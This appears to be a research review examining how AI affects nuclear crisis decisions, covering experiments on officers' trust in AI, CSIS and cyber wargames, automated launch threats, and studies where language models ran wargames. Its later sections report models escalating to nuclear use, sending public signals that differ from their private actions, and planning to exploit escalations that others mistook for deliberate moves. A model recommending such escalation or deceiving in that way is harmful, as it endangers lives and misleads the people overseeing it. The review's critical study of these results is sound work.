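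Explanations also weaken the case that distrust keeps people safe. They can close the gap between AI and human sources by raising approval of strikes recommended by AI, lowering approval of strikes recommended by human officers, or both. If approval of the AI's strikes rises, the explanation has removed the restraint, which would be an improvement where the AI is right but would endanger more people where it is wrong. Since developers have good reason to make their systems more persuasive, the caution in these experiments may not last.

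A lower approval rate for strikes based on AI information can't rule out automation bias. If officers approved 80% of mistaken strikes when the information came from humans and 70% when it came from AI, they would trust the AI less than people but still approve far too many of its mistakes. Ruling out automation bias requires giving participants wrong advice that they can check, as in the easier rounds of the West Point study, whose design follows an earlier nine-country experiment by Horowitz and Kahn.

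### Cautious officers and a destructive campaign

The Israeli result seems at odds with accounts of the war in Gaza. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI helped Israel kill more Palestinians than ever before by generating targets at unprecedented speed, and that it made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The Israeli military says that trained people make the decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*.

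Another reader of Schneier's post asks how the finding of aversion to AI fits with reports, which the paper mentions, that operators approved some suggestions from the Israeli system Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. The reader wonders whether participants behaved differently because they were being watched. Kahn and colleagues think the initial reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an individual officer's doubts may matter less than the rules the officer works under.

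Even if every officer distrusts the AI, the number of strikes can rise because the AI proposes so many targets. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 90% of the analysts' targets and only half of the AI's, strikes would still increase from 90 to 9,125. Shereshevsky presents this danger as a theoretical argument and considers it an open question whether states fighting a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without such systems.

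The same multiplication applies to nuclear warnings, although a president would receive far fewer than 50 a day, because a system that looks for signs of an attack in advance could raise alarms that today's satellites and radars never would. If it tripled the number of false alarms and halved the chance that a leader acted on each one, the overall risk of acting on a false alarm would rise by half.

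### Distrust or a sound discount

Being more cautious about an AI's report does not have to be a bias. If a leader knows roughly how often human analysts raise false alarms and has little idea how often the AI does, it can be reasonable to give the AI's warning less weight. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

**Chance that the attack is real = *p* × *h* ÷ [*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]**

Here *p* is the chance of an attack as judged before the warning arrives, *h* is the chance that the source gives a warning when there is an attack, and *f* is the chance that it gives one when there is no attack.

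Suppose that *p* is 5% and *h* is 90% for both sources. Human analysts have a known false-alarm rate of 1%, so their warning raises the chance of an attack to about 83%. The leader thinks the AI probably has the same rate, but sees a one in ten chance that it has a serious flaw and a rate of 30%. The average, 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, is 3.9%, and using it for *f* puts the chance of an attack at about 55%. Burga's participants tended to launch above an estimated risk of about 61%, so someone with that threshold would launch on the analysts' warning but not on the AI's, even with no prejudice against machines.

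The same reasoning could explain why the Israeli participants' preference for human sources was stronger when more civilians were at risk. An officer might be 83% sure of a target that human analysts identified and 55% sure of one from the AI. If the strike would harm few civilians, the officer might need to be only 50% sure and would approve both targets. If it would harm many, the officer might need to be 75% sure and would approve only the analysts' target. The gap in approval appears when the stakes rise, even though the officer's opinion of the AI has not changed. Seeing the source data would shrink the gap, because the officer could judge the evidence directly and depend less on the AI's unknown error rate.

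The main Israeli findings therefore fit a reasonable decision to give the AI's information less weight about as well as they fit algorithm aversion. Calling the behaviour aversion requires some reason to think that the AI's information was at least as reliable as the officers' and that participants had grounds to know this.

But people rarely know the error rate of human analysts either. American intelligence agencies were wrong about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, and a leader who assumes that human analysis is dependable may be giving people the benefit of the doubt. The results of the retaliation experiment are also harder to explain as doubt about AI's accuracy, because participants had no report to doubt. They are better evidence that experts hold machines to a harsher standard, although worry about a repeated fault could partly explain them.

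Researchers could separate these explanations by telling respondents the error rates of the AI and human reports and making them equal. If respondents still preferred the human report, an unknown error rate could not be the reason. If the preference disappeared, most of the caution was probably a reasonable response to not knowing the error rate.

Caution might also come from the way an aid presents its findings. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with national security professionals and found that they were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering further information, when assessments used numerical probabilities instead of vaguer language. An AI aid would often give a percentage where a human analyst might write "likely". Leaders who became more cautious when given such an aid might be reacting to the percentage rather than to the AI.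 An experiment could test this by presenting both AI and human reports in two versions, one with a percentage and one in words.

### What distrust would do in a nuclear crisis

Distrust of AI makes people more cautious only when the AI's report is alarming. When the report is reassuring, ignoring it can make an attack more likely. The crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct output and shot down an airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. People could likewise reject a nuclear decision aid's correct report that an apparent launch was a sensor fault.

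| What the AI reports | If an attack is under way | If there is no attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | Distrust delays the response to a real attack | Distrust helps to prevent a launch on a false alarm |
| **No attack** | Distrust keeps people looking for an attack the AI missed | Distrust removes a correct reason to hold back |

The experiment on AI intelligence and the Israeli study both concern reports that could justify using force. They provide little evidence about the bottom row of the table, which matters because one of the main hopes for AI in nuclear warning is that it will recognise false alarms.

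Rejecting a correct warning also has different consequences in a nuclear crisis. An officer who turns down an airstrike can often wait for better information, but a president who disbelieves a correct missile warning may lose land-based missiles, command posts and the chance to move to safety. The United States would still have missiles on submarines at sea, so a president could wait without necessarily losing the ability to retaliate. That is a strong reason to be cautious about any single warning, whether a person or a machine produced it. But a president who thinks most of the country's forces are about to be destroyed may be unwilling to wait, and nobody in these experiments was under that pressure.

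The president also might not know that AI was involved. Participants in the experiments were judging the source of the information along with the information itself. In a real crisis, an AI might help warning teams rate their confidence that an attack was under way, and the president would then hear that rating from the head of Strategic Command. A president who would hesitate over a computer's warning might readily act on the same warning from a general.

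## The view that AI alone does not raise nuclear risk, and the wargames behind it

The two views so far disagree about whether people trust AI too much or too little, but both expect it to change what leaders do. Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias expect it to change much less. In *Algorithmic Stability*, a report on wargames they ran in early 2023 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, they write that AI "does not pose risks on its own". They expect people to still manage a crisis through diplomacy, economic pressure and threats of force, with AI helping them cope with the information. The games are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they had only 29 players and never compared a crisis with AI to one without it. Larger studies suggest that new technology can make nuclear use more likely, though mostly in ways other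 than by advising a leader.

### Why better information might steady a crisis

Rivals find restraint harder when they are unsure of each other's strength and determination. If AI helps each side make sense of more information, they may misjudge each other less, which CSIS argues would support deterrence. CSIS also objects that forecasts of "flash wars", in which machines escalate a conflict before people can step in, came from literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games, and that nobody had tested them.

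Some players in the CSIS games feared that a rival's AI would mistake extra reconnaissance for preparations to attack. Jensen and his colleagues think this unlikely, because states often step up reconnaissance but rarely go to war, so a model trained on past cases would predict no war.

Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose that a surge in reconnaissance comes before 90% of attacks but also happens in 10% of months without an attack, and that an attack comes in one month out of 1,000. After a surge, the chance of an attack is still only about 0.9%. But the model needs an accurate base rate of attacks to calculate this. Rautenbach expects developers to train warning systems largely on simulations, and if half of the simulated months ended in an attack, the estimated chance after the same surge would be 90% unless the developers corrected for the inflated base rate.

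CSIS also assumes that no senior leader would hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* agrees that governments are unlikely to let machines decide on a launch, but argues that AI is making people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. CSIS similarly concedes that the risk lies in how people interact with algorithms during a crisis.

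Given that concession, the claim that AI is harmless "on its own" is not very reassuring, because nobody proposes to use it that way. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was false and that staff had prepared it with the help of AI. American forces came close to boarding the ship. An analyst had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Whether the analyst or the software was more to blame, the mistake nearly caused a confrontation at sea between two nuclear powers.

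### A rival whose AI is known or unknown

All players in the CSIS games had at least ten years of experience in national security. They played as Green State, which has a treaty to defend its small ally, Orange State. Purple State, the rival, has a dispute with Orange over maritime territory. Green and Purple both have nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. The designers invented the countries so that opinions about real ones, such as China, would affect play less.

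The designers also scripted Purple to become more aggressive in every round whatever the players did, so everyone faced the same crisis. They randomly split the players into two groups, put them in separate rooms and gave them identical briefings except for the intelligence on Purple's AI. One group learned how capable the AI was, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it.

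| Round | What Purple did | What players chose | Known AI compared with unknown AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Began a standoff over Orange | Three options from a list of 24, covering diplomacy, information, economic pressure and military force | No significant difference in the mix of options or their average severity |
| 2 | Fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing up to 20 of Orange's personnel and four of Green's advisers | A military response, and which part of Purple's military network to hit | No significant difference in targets or perceived nuclear risk |
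| 3 | Struck across Orange and Green with conventional weapons, hitting Green's satellites and early-warning radars, and threatened nuclear use | The same choices as in round 2 | No significant difference in perceived nuclear risk, but stronger conventional strikes when the AI was unknown |

The similar averages in round 1 may hide a difference between the groups. CSIS graded each option from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe). Players who knew about Purple's AI chose level 1 ten times and level 3 fourteen times, with level 3 making up 36% of their choices. Players who did not know chose level 1 four times and level 3 twenty-three times, with level 3 making up 60%. CSIS suggests that the first group trusted Purple's AI to notice weak signals, while the second used firmer moves to find out what Purple could do.

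Those percentages imply about 39 choices per group, or 13 players each, so the counts seem to leave out a few of the 29 players. A simple test of the level 3 figures gives a p-value of about 0.04. But the test treats each group's 39 choices as independent, although each player made three of them, and level 3 is only one of six levels where a gap might have appeared. The pattern is not established, but it is worth testing again.

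To measure nuclear risk, CSIS asked players to rate how far Purple might escalate in response to their military action, from 1 (no risk) to 6 (a large-scale nuclear attack on civilians). In round 2, both groups expected limited conventional retaliation. In round 3, both saw a greater risk of conventional strikes on their nuclear forces. The similarity between the groups' answers is the main evidence that AI did not affect the risk of nuclear war.

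But these are perceptions, and the two groups acted differently. In round 3, players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. Players without that knowledge struck harder, arguing that they should "escalate to de-escalate". If harder strikes make nuclear retaliation more likely, the second group ran a greater risk without noticing it. CSIS itself concludes that gaps in intelligence about a rival's AI make escalation more likely once fighting has begun, and recommends that nuclear rivals discuss their algorithms before a crisis.

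The games also did not test the effect of AI itself, because Purple had AI in both conditions. They compared players who knew more about Purple's AI with players who knew less. To find out whether AI raises nuclear risk, CSIS would have needed a third group facing a Purple without AI, which its report lists as future work.

The players also had no AI decision aid, so the games can't contradict Burga's result or the experiments in which experts discounted AI intelligence. The games came closest to addressing decision aids in round 2, when some players worried that attacking Purple's communications would leave its algorithms with only old data, which might lead them to give Purple's leaders worse advice. A decision aid could make a crisis more dangerous in this way, but the players only discussed the possibility, and CSIS did not measure its effect.

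### How much 29 players can show

A result of "no significant difference" is informative only if the study would probably have found a difference that mattered. For two groups of equal size, the smallest difference in averages that a study can reliably detect is roughly:

**Detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ *n*)**

The result is in standard deviations, which measure how much individual answers vary, and *n* is the number of players in each group. The 2.8 comes from the usual requirements of a 0.05 significance limit and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 15 players in each group, the result is about 1.0.

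If players' ratings of nuclear risk had a standard deviation of one point, the group averages would have had to differ by a full point on the six-point scale for the games to detect the difference reliably. One point is the difference between expecting a limited conventional clash and expecting strikes on nuclear forces. A half-point difference could matter a great deal in a real crisis, but games of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. CSIS would have needed about 390 players in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

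Even these figures are too generous, because they assume that players answered independently. Players in the same room discussed the crisis and influenced one another. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

**Effective sample size = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]**

Here *m* is the number of people in each room and *r* is the correlation between their answers. If all 15 players in a group shared a room and *r* was only 0.1, they would provide about as much information as six independent players, and the detectable difference would rise to about 1.6 standard deviations.

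Because players shared rooms, it is also hard to separate the effect of the briefing from the players' influence on each other. One persuasive player could have convinced a room to strike harder, and the difference would look like an effect of not knowing about Purple's AI. The round 3 result is therefore uncertain too, even though it is statistically significant. CSIS also made at least six comparisons between the groups. Even if nothing had any effect, six independent tests would have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result.

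The games are consistent with AI making no difference, but also with a large effect in either direction. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations, a wider range of players and more people from outside the United States.

### Confidence in one's own technology

The cyber wargames in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer 2023) had many more players, 580 in all. The paper treats each of the 115 teams as a single decision-maker, which avoids much of the problem with shared rooms. The games involved cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. No team received advice from an AI, but the games directly tested whether a new technology makes people more willing to use nuclear weapons.

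Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first crisis, an equally powerful neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region and seized the region. In the second, worse crisis, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each crisis, choosing from 16 kinds of action. Nobody played the enemy or decided what happened next. About 71% of players were American, and just over half had at least 15 years of professional experience. Only 16% described themselves as nuclear experts.

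The researchers randomly varied whether each team had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They also randomly varied whether the team learned that the enemy had the same kind of weapon to use against them.

| Team had the cyber weapon | Enemy had the cyber weapon | Nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
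|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 41% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 38% | 11% |
| No | Yes | 28% | 0% |
| No | No | 28% | 0% |

Every team that used nuclear weapons had the cyber weapon, and no team that was merely vulnerable used them. Many scholars had predicted the opposite, that vulnerable states would strike first, before they lost the ability to strike. If the four conditions were about the same size, about nine teams used nuclear weapons, and chance would put them all in the group with the cyber weapon or all in the group without it only about three times in a thousand. The difference in nuclear alerts during the first crisis is much less certain, because chance would produce one that large about one time in five.

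Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence. The briefings described the team's cyber weapon and the enemy's with almost the same warnings about uncertainty, but players seemed to take the warnings more seriously when their own team was the target. In the second crisis, 43 teams planned to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 of them relied on a cyberattack to do it.

Calling this overconfidence is slightly unfair to teams that had the weapon, because they were told in the briefing that it had "a high probability of success" and no game tested whether it would have worked. In the second crisis, just over 30% of the teams without the weapon still wrote such an attack into their plans, which is better evidence of overconfidence.

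Vulnerable teams were more restrained because they doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work. But many tried to remove the doubt by giving lower-ranking commanders authority to launch, or even automating the launch. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the enemy successfully attacked the command system, so a cyberattack alone could have started a nuclear war. These were players in a game, and only some were officials. Still, some teams gave up control because they were afraid of losing it, which undermines the CSIS assumption that leaders would never give up control in a crisis.

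Other results fit the CSIS view better. In the first crisis, teams in every condition relied mainly on diplomacy and sanctions, and none used nuclear weapons. In the second, 91% still did not use them, although 81% put their nuclear forces on alert. One player who pushed for nuclear use was "overruled and impeached as head of executive" by teammates.

How far the findings from the cyber games apply to AI depends on what the AI does. A system that appeared to locate all of an enemy's missile launchers would be much like the cyber weapon, because it would make a disarming attack look possible. Its users might also give too little attention to warnings about its accuracy. An aid that only warned of an incoming attack would not give its owner this advantage, so the cyber games provide little evidence about its effects.

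The CSIS and cyber games also suggest that uncertainty can make people either more or less aggressive. CSIS players who were unsure about a rival's AI struck harder with conventional weapons, while cyber teams that were unsure about their own nuclear command held back from using nuclear weapons. A leader who doubts what the enemy can do may want to test or weaken it, but one who doubts that a launch order will get through has less reason to start a nuclear war. The comparison is loose because the two findings involve different kinds of weapons.

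### An AI that fires on the wrong ship

The Hoover Institution's Taiwan wargame features a military AI system closer to one that leaders might soon have to make decisions about. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes playing it in Washington in autumn 2025 with political staffers and experts on China. The players acted as vice-chairs of China's Central Military Commission, advising President Xi Jinping during a standoff with the US Navy in which a Chinese militia vessel had already fired on an American helicopter.

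The commander of the Chinese fleet asked to switch on an AI system that would link the defences of all the ships, tell friend from foe and fire on threats. The system had been right 95% of the time in tests but had never been used in combat. Keating's group recommended switching it on in a mode that required a person to give the final order to fire, which makes it an AI decision aid in that mode.

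A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing some of those aboard. American politicians demanded retaliation, and the United States moved towards a formal alliance with Taiwan. The malfunction was scripted, so the game cannot show how likely such an accident is, or that AI would cause more accidents than frightened sailors would.

The players did choose the level of human control. Keating reports that every group kept a human in the loop throughout, however dangerous the crisis became. This supports the CSIS view that leaders will resist handing over control, although the players had good reason to be careful because the system was right only 95% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would be more likely than not to make at least one mistake in 14 identifications.

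An earlier version of the game, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), gave players a reason to choose full autonomy. Players advised the American president about a similar system, which the briefing said would be 25–30% more effective in combat if it could fire without waiting for a person. The briefing also ranked the president's priorities as protecting American lives first, limiting damage to the ships second and avoiding escalation third. A team that followed this ranking strictly might choose autonomy even if doing so made war with China more likely.

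The Taiwan script also shows that keeping a human in the loop may not be enough. The players took the cautious option, but in the story the system fired anyway, and they had to deal with the American reaction. That reaction could be severe, since the experts in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's accident experiment were less forgiving when AI was involved.

### Threats that nobody can call off

Even if AI never gives a leader bad advice, a state might use it to frighten its enemies. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. A leader could make the threat more believable by handing the launch decision to a machine that would act regardless of the consequences. The Soviet Union partly automated this decision with a system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. If the system detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and lost contact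 with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a bunker.

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested such threats in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirmed the threat in both versions.

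In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, automation raised the estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by 12.3 percentage points. It also made people more willing to back down. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line was 20% with automation and 10.9% without it. Between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it.

The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, used less dramatic wording and dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation again made the threat more credible. Its effect on willingness to back down was in the same direction as before but no longer statistically significant.

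The third experiment was on 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), who each read both versions in random order. Their support for crossing the red line was about nine percentage points lower when the launch was automated, a difference of about ten or eleven MPs. Yet automation did not make the threat more credible to them. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at 39.1% with automation and 38.5% without it.

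It seems odd that MPs would back down more readily from an automated threat if they found it no more believable than a human-controlled one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, and unwilling to gamble on them. MPs might also have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because MPs were asked for a single estimate of the risk and not how sure they were of it.

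The size of the effect on MPs also depends on how it is measured. The 2025 version includes a third, vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that threat, an explicit automated threat cut support for crossing the red line by 13.3 percentage points when answers on a seven-point scale were reduced to yes or no. Automation accounts for about nine of those points, or two-thirds. On the full scale, the total shift was 0.56 points, and automation accounts for only 0.18, or about a third. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls the effects "meaningful but modest", which seems right for the public, but the effect on MPs may be less than modest.

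These experiments concern a rival's launch system, so they do not show how leaders would treat advice from their own AI. But they are relevant to the broader claim that AI leaves nuclear risk unchanged. If automation helps a state get its way, that state has a reason to remove the human who might catch a false alarm. Similarly, some of the vulnerable teams in the cyber games planned to announce their automated or delegated launch orders to deter the enemy.

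An automated nuclear threat can raise the overall risk of a nuclear strike even if it makes the other side more likely to back down, because a launch becomes more likely if the other side doesn't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that NATO intervenes and, if Putin makes the decision, a 40% chance that Russia responds with a nuclear weapon. The overall risk is then 20%. Automation that reduced the chance of intervention by nine percentage points, to 41%, would still raise the overall risk if the chance of a launch after intervention exceeded about 49%. A system that worked as advertised would launch almost every time NATO intervened, so the risk would roughly double, even before counting accidents.

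In the first experiment, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of a mistaken Russian launch by over 13 points, but it did not significantly change MPs' estimates. If leaders share the MPs' confidence, fear of accidents may do less to stop them from building an automated system.

In a real crisis, intelligence agencies might not be able to confirm that the machine was switched on. A state would be unlikely to share the code, and it could get some of the benefit by bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz think a bluff might work if the other side believed there was a reasonable chance it was true. But a government whose bluff had failed might decide that it had to build the system to be believed next time.

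## The view that the danger lies in what the AI recommends

An AI decision aid, unlike an automated launch system, can affect a launch only through what it tells people. On this view, the risk depends on how often the AI recommends escalation, because some people will sometimes follow its advice.

Researchers have tested how readily language models escalate by putting them in charge of imaginary countries, comparing them with human experts, and asking them multiple-choice questions. The results range from nuclear use in nearly every game to nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers. The argument also depends on how people respond to a model's advice, which none of these studies measured.

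### Two chances multiplied

As a formula, the argument is:

**Added risk = *q* × (*e*₁ − *e*₀)**

Here *q* is the chance that the AI urges escalation in a crisis, *e*₁ is the chance that a leader escalates after that advice, and *e*₀ is the chance that the same leader would have escalated in the same crisis without it. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| System | AI urges escalation (*q*) | Leader escalates without the advice (*e*₀) | Leader escalates with the advice (*e*₁) | Added risk |
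|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20% | 10% | 25% | 3 points |
| More escalatory | 40% | 10% | 25% | 6 points |
| More persuasive | 20% | 10% | 40% | 6 points |

Leaders with the basic system hold back three times out of four when it recommends escalation, but their overall chance of escalating still rises from 10% to 13%. The more escalatory system raises that chance by twice as much, even though people trust it no more than the basic one. A developer could make the basic system more escalatory with a software update, and the users might not notice.

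The only direct estimate of the part in brackets is the rise of about 23 points in Burga's experiment, which is very imprecise.

The formula leaves out advice to hold back, which could make a crisis safer. Suppose the basic system urges restraint in the other 80% of crises, and this cuts the chance of escalation in those crises from 10% to 6%. That lowers the overall risk by 3.2 percentage points, slightly more than the advice to escalate adds. Researchers would need to measure the effects of both kinds of advice to know whether an aid is dangerous overall.

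### Language models in charge of a country

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

Nuclear use was far more common in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total.

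Each turn, every model first assessed the crisis, its opponent and its own judgement, and then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action that did not have to match it. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, which begins with a limited strike on a military target. In the one exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, Claude never did, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

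The 95% figure slightly overstates how readily the models used nuclear weapons. It is the share of games in which at least one side crossed the threshold. Payne's figures for the individual models imply that 32 of the 42 sides, or 76%, did so. Some of those 32 may not have used a nuclear weapon, because the scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited strike. King's College London's summary of the study, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, also gives a figure of 95%, but for games in which both sides made nuclear signals.

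Payne also reports that 86% of games had an accident, meaning an escalation beyond what a player had chosen. The program caused these accidents, not the models. Whenever a player made a nuclear signal or went further, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing the action with one to three steps more severe an action. Players made at least 13 such moves per game on average. With 13 moves, a 10% risk per move would produce at least one accident in 75% of games, and a 15% risk would do so in 88%. The 86% therefore mostly reflects odds that Payne built into the program, and is weak evidence of how often AI would cause accidental escalation in a real crisis.

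When an accident changed a player's move, only that player knew it was an accident. Some models then planned to exploit the false impression that the move was deliberate, for example by using their new reputation for recklessness to hold on to territory.

### What the games rewarded

Payne's scoring favoured escalation. After each turn, the side that had taken the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Some briefings also encouraged escalation. According to one, whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate".

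GPT-5.2's results show how much the set-up could matter. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, where a player who was behind would soon run out of turns, it used them every time and won six of eight. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

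League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected AI players to escalate, but at first they did not. The game put two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, into a military crisis over an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, although they held nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance in its favour, but the players again avoided war and this time held no demonstrations. In the third version, Red was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

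Red's objective is the only change League and Dawson report between the second and third versions, so it is the most likely cause. But they ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, and League and Dawson say they do not know which difference between the studies explains why their early games stayed peaceful.

How to make an aid safer depends on why it recommends escalation. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the text that models learn from, which they say is full of coercion and deterrence theory and contains much less about de-escalation. If they are right, developers would have to change the models. League and Dawson offer the alternative that escalation comes from the objectives in the game, in which case users could reduce the danger by changing what they ask for.

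Even so, League and Dawson's peaceful games are only mildly reassuring about decision aids. A government that consulted an AI in a crisis would usually give it an objective, much as League and Dawson gave Red one. An instruction to settle a dispute on favourable terms, with no mention of avoiding nuclear war, might be enough to produce dangerous advice. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same crisis with differently worded objectives.

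### Experts and models in the same game

Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have escalated less. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared human and AI players in a game without nuclear weapons. They used the American version of the Taiwan wargame, with its AI system for defending warships.

The 214 national security experts played in 48 teams. On the first move, each team recommended when the ships could open fire and how much control to give the AI. The system then killed Chinese militia members by mistake, whatever the team had recommended, and the team had to plan a response. The researchers randomly varied the system's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China then tried to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

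GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played separately from the experts. For the main comparison, each model played 80 times, each time writing a discussion among six imaginary team members and then stating the team's choices.

The experts and the models responded to the crisis in broadly similar ways. China's behaviour affected the choices of both, and the accuracy of the AI weapon affected neither. Crew training made a difference only to GPT-3.5. The similarity was weaker for individual actions:

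| Player | Actions, out of 21, with no significant difference from the experts | Chance of an aggressive second move after a restrained first move |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 86% |

The agreement in the middle column may be weaker than it appears, because 48 human teams are too few to detect small differences. The last column is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the experts runs from 50% to 78%.

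The models clearly differed from the experts on some choices. All three chose the fairly cautious instruction "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the AI pick targets, with a human deciding whether to fire. After the accident, all three models were more likely to increase weapons production at home.

This study had mixed results, although *AI Arms and Influence* cites it as finding that language models were significantly more aggressive than people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts when they stated their choices without writing a discussion first, and writing one brought them closer to the human level. GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts as its discussions grew longer.

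The measure of aggression is also crude. On the second move, it counts everything except diplomacy and economic incentives as aggressive, including gathering intelligence and trying to preserve the status quo. A higher score could therefore reflect more spying or weapons production rather than more attacks. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare players with one another.

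Both models also moved away from restraint when the researchers' instructions included the president's priorities, which ranked avoiding escalation last. GPT-3.5 chose to fire on nearby Chinese vessels about 17 percentage points more often than when the instructions left those priorities out. GPT-4 did not fire more often, but it was 24 points less likely to choose "hold fire unless fired upon".

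The simulated team members rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that the members had to discuss the options. Describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the team's choices. A model that simulated a committee this badly would be a poor substitute for real advisers, who can overrule one another, as teammates did in the cyber wargames.

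These are failures to imitate people. The researchers told the models to be as accurate as possible about how humans would behave, so the models were predicting a team's choices rather than giving advice. The same models might have recommended something quite different to a president who asked what to do.

### Asking models what a state should do

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing advice. It describes 151 scenarios in which a model has to recommend what a state should do. Seventy-six concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest cover arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to respond when another state might build them. CSIS and the company Scale AI announced the benchmark in December 2026, and its creators include Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, who also ran the CSIS wargames.

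In the escalation scenarios, the model chose among no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force and using nuclear force. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike. They ran each version five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

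The eight models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. In the escalation scenarios, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers. Almost all of these answers were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude never recommended it. A model that picked at random would have chosen one of the two nuclear options 40% of the time.

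Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9%. An average level of escalation would not show these rare nuclear recommendations, which may matter most.

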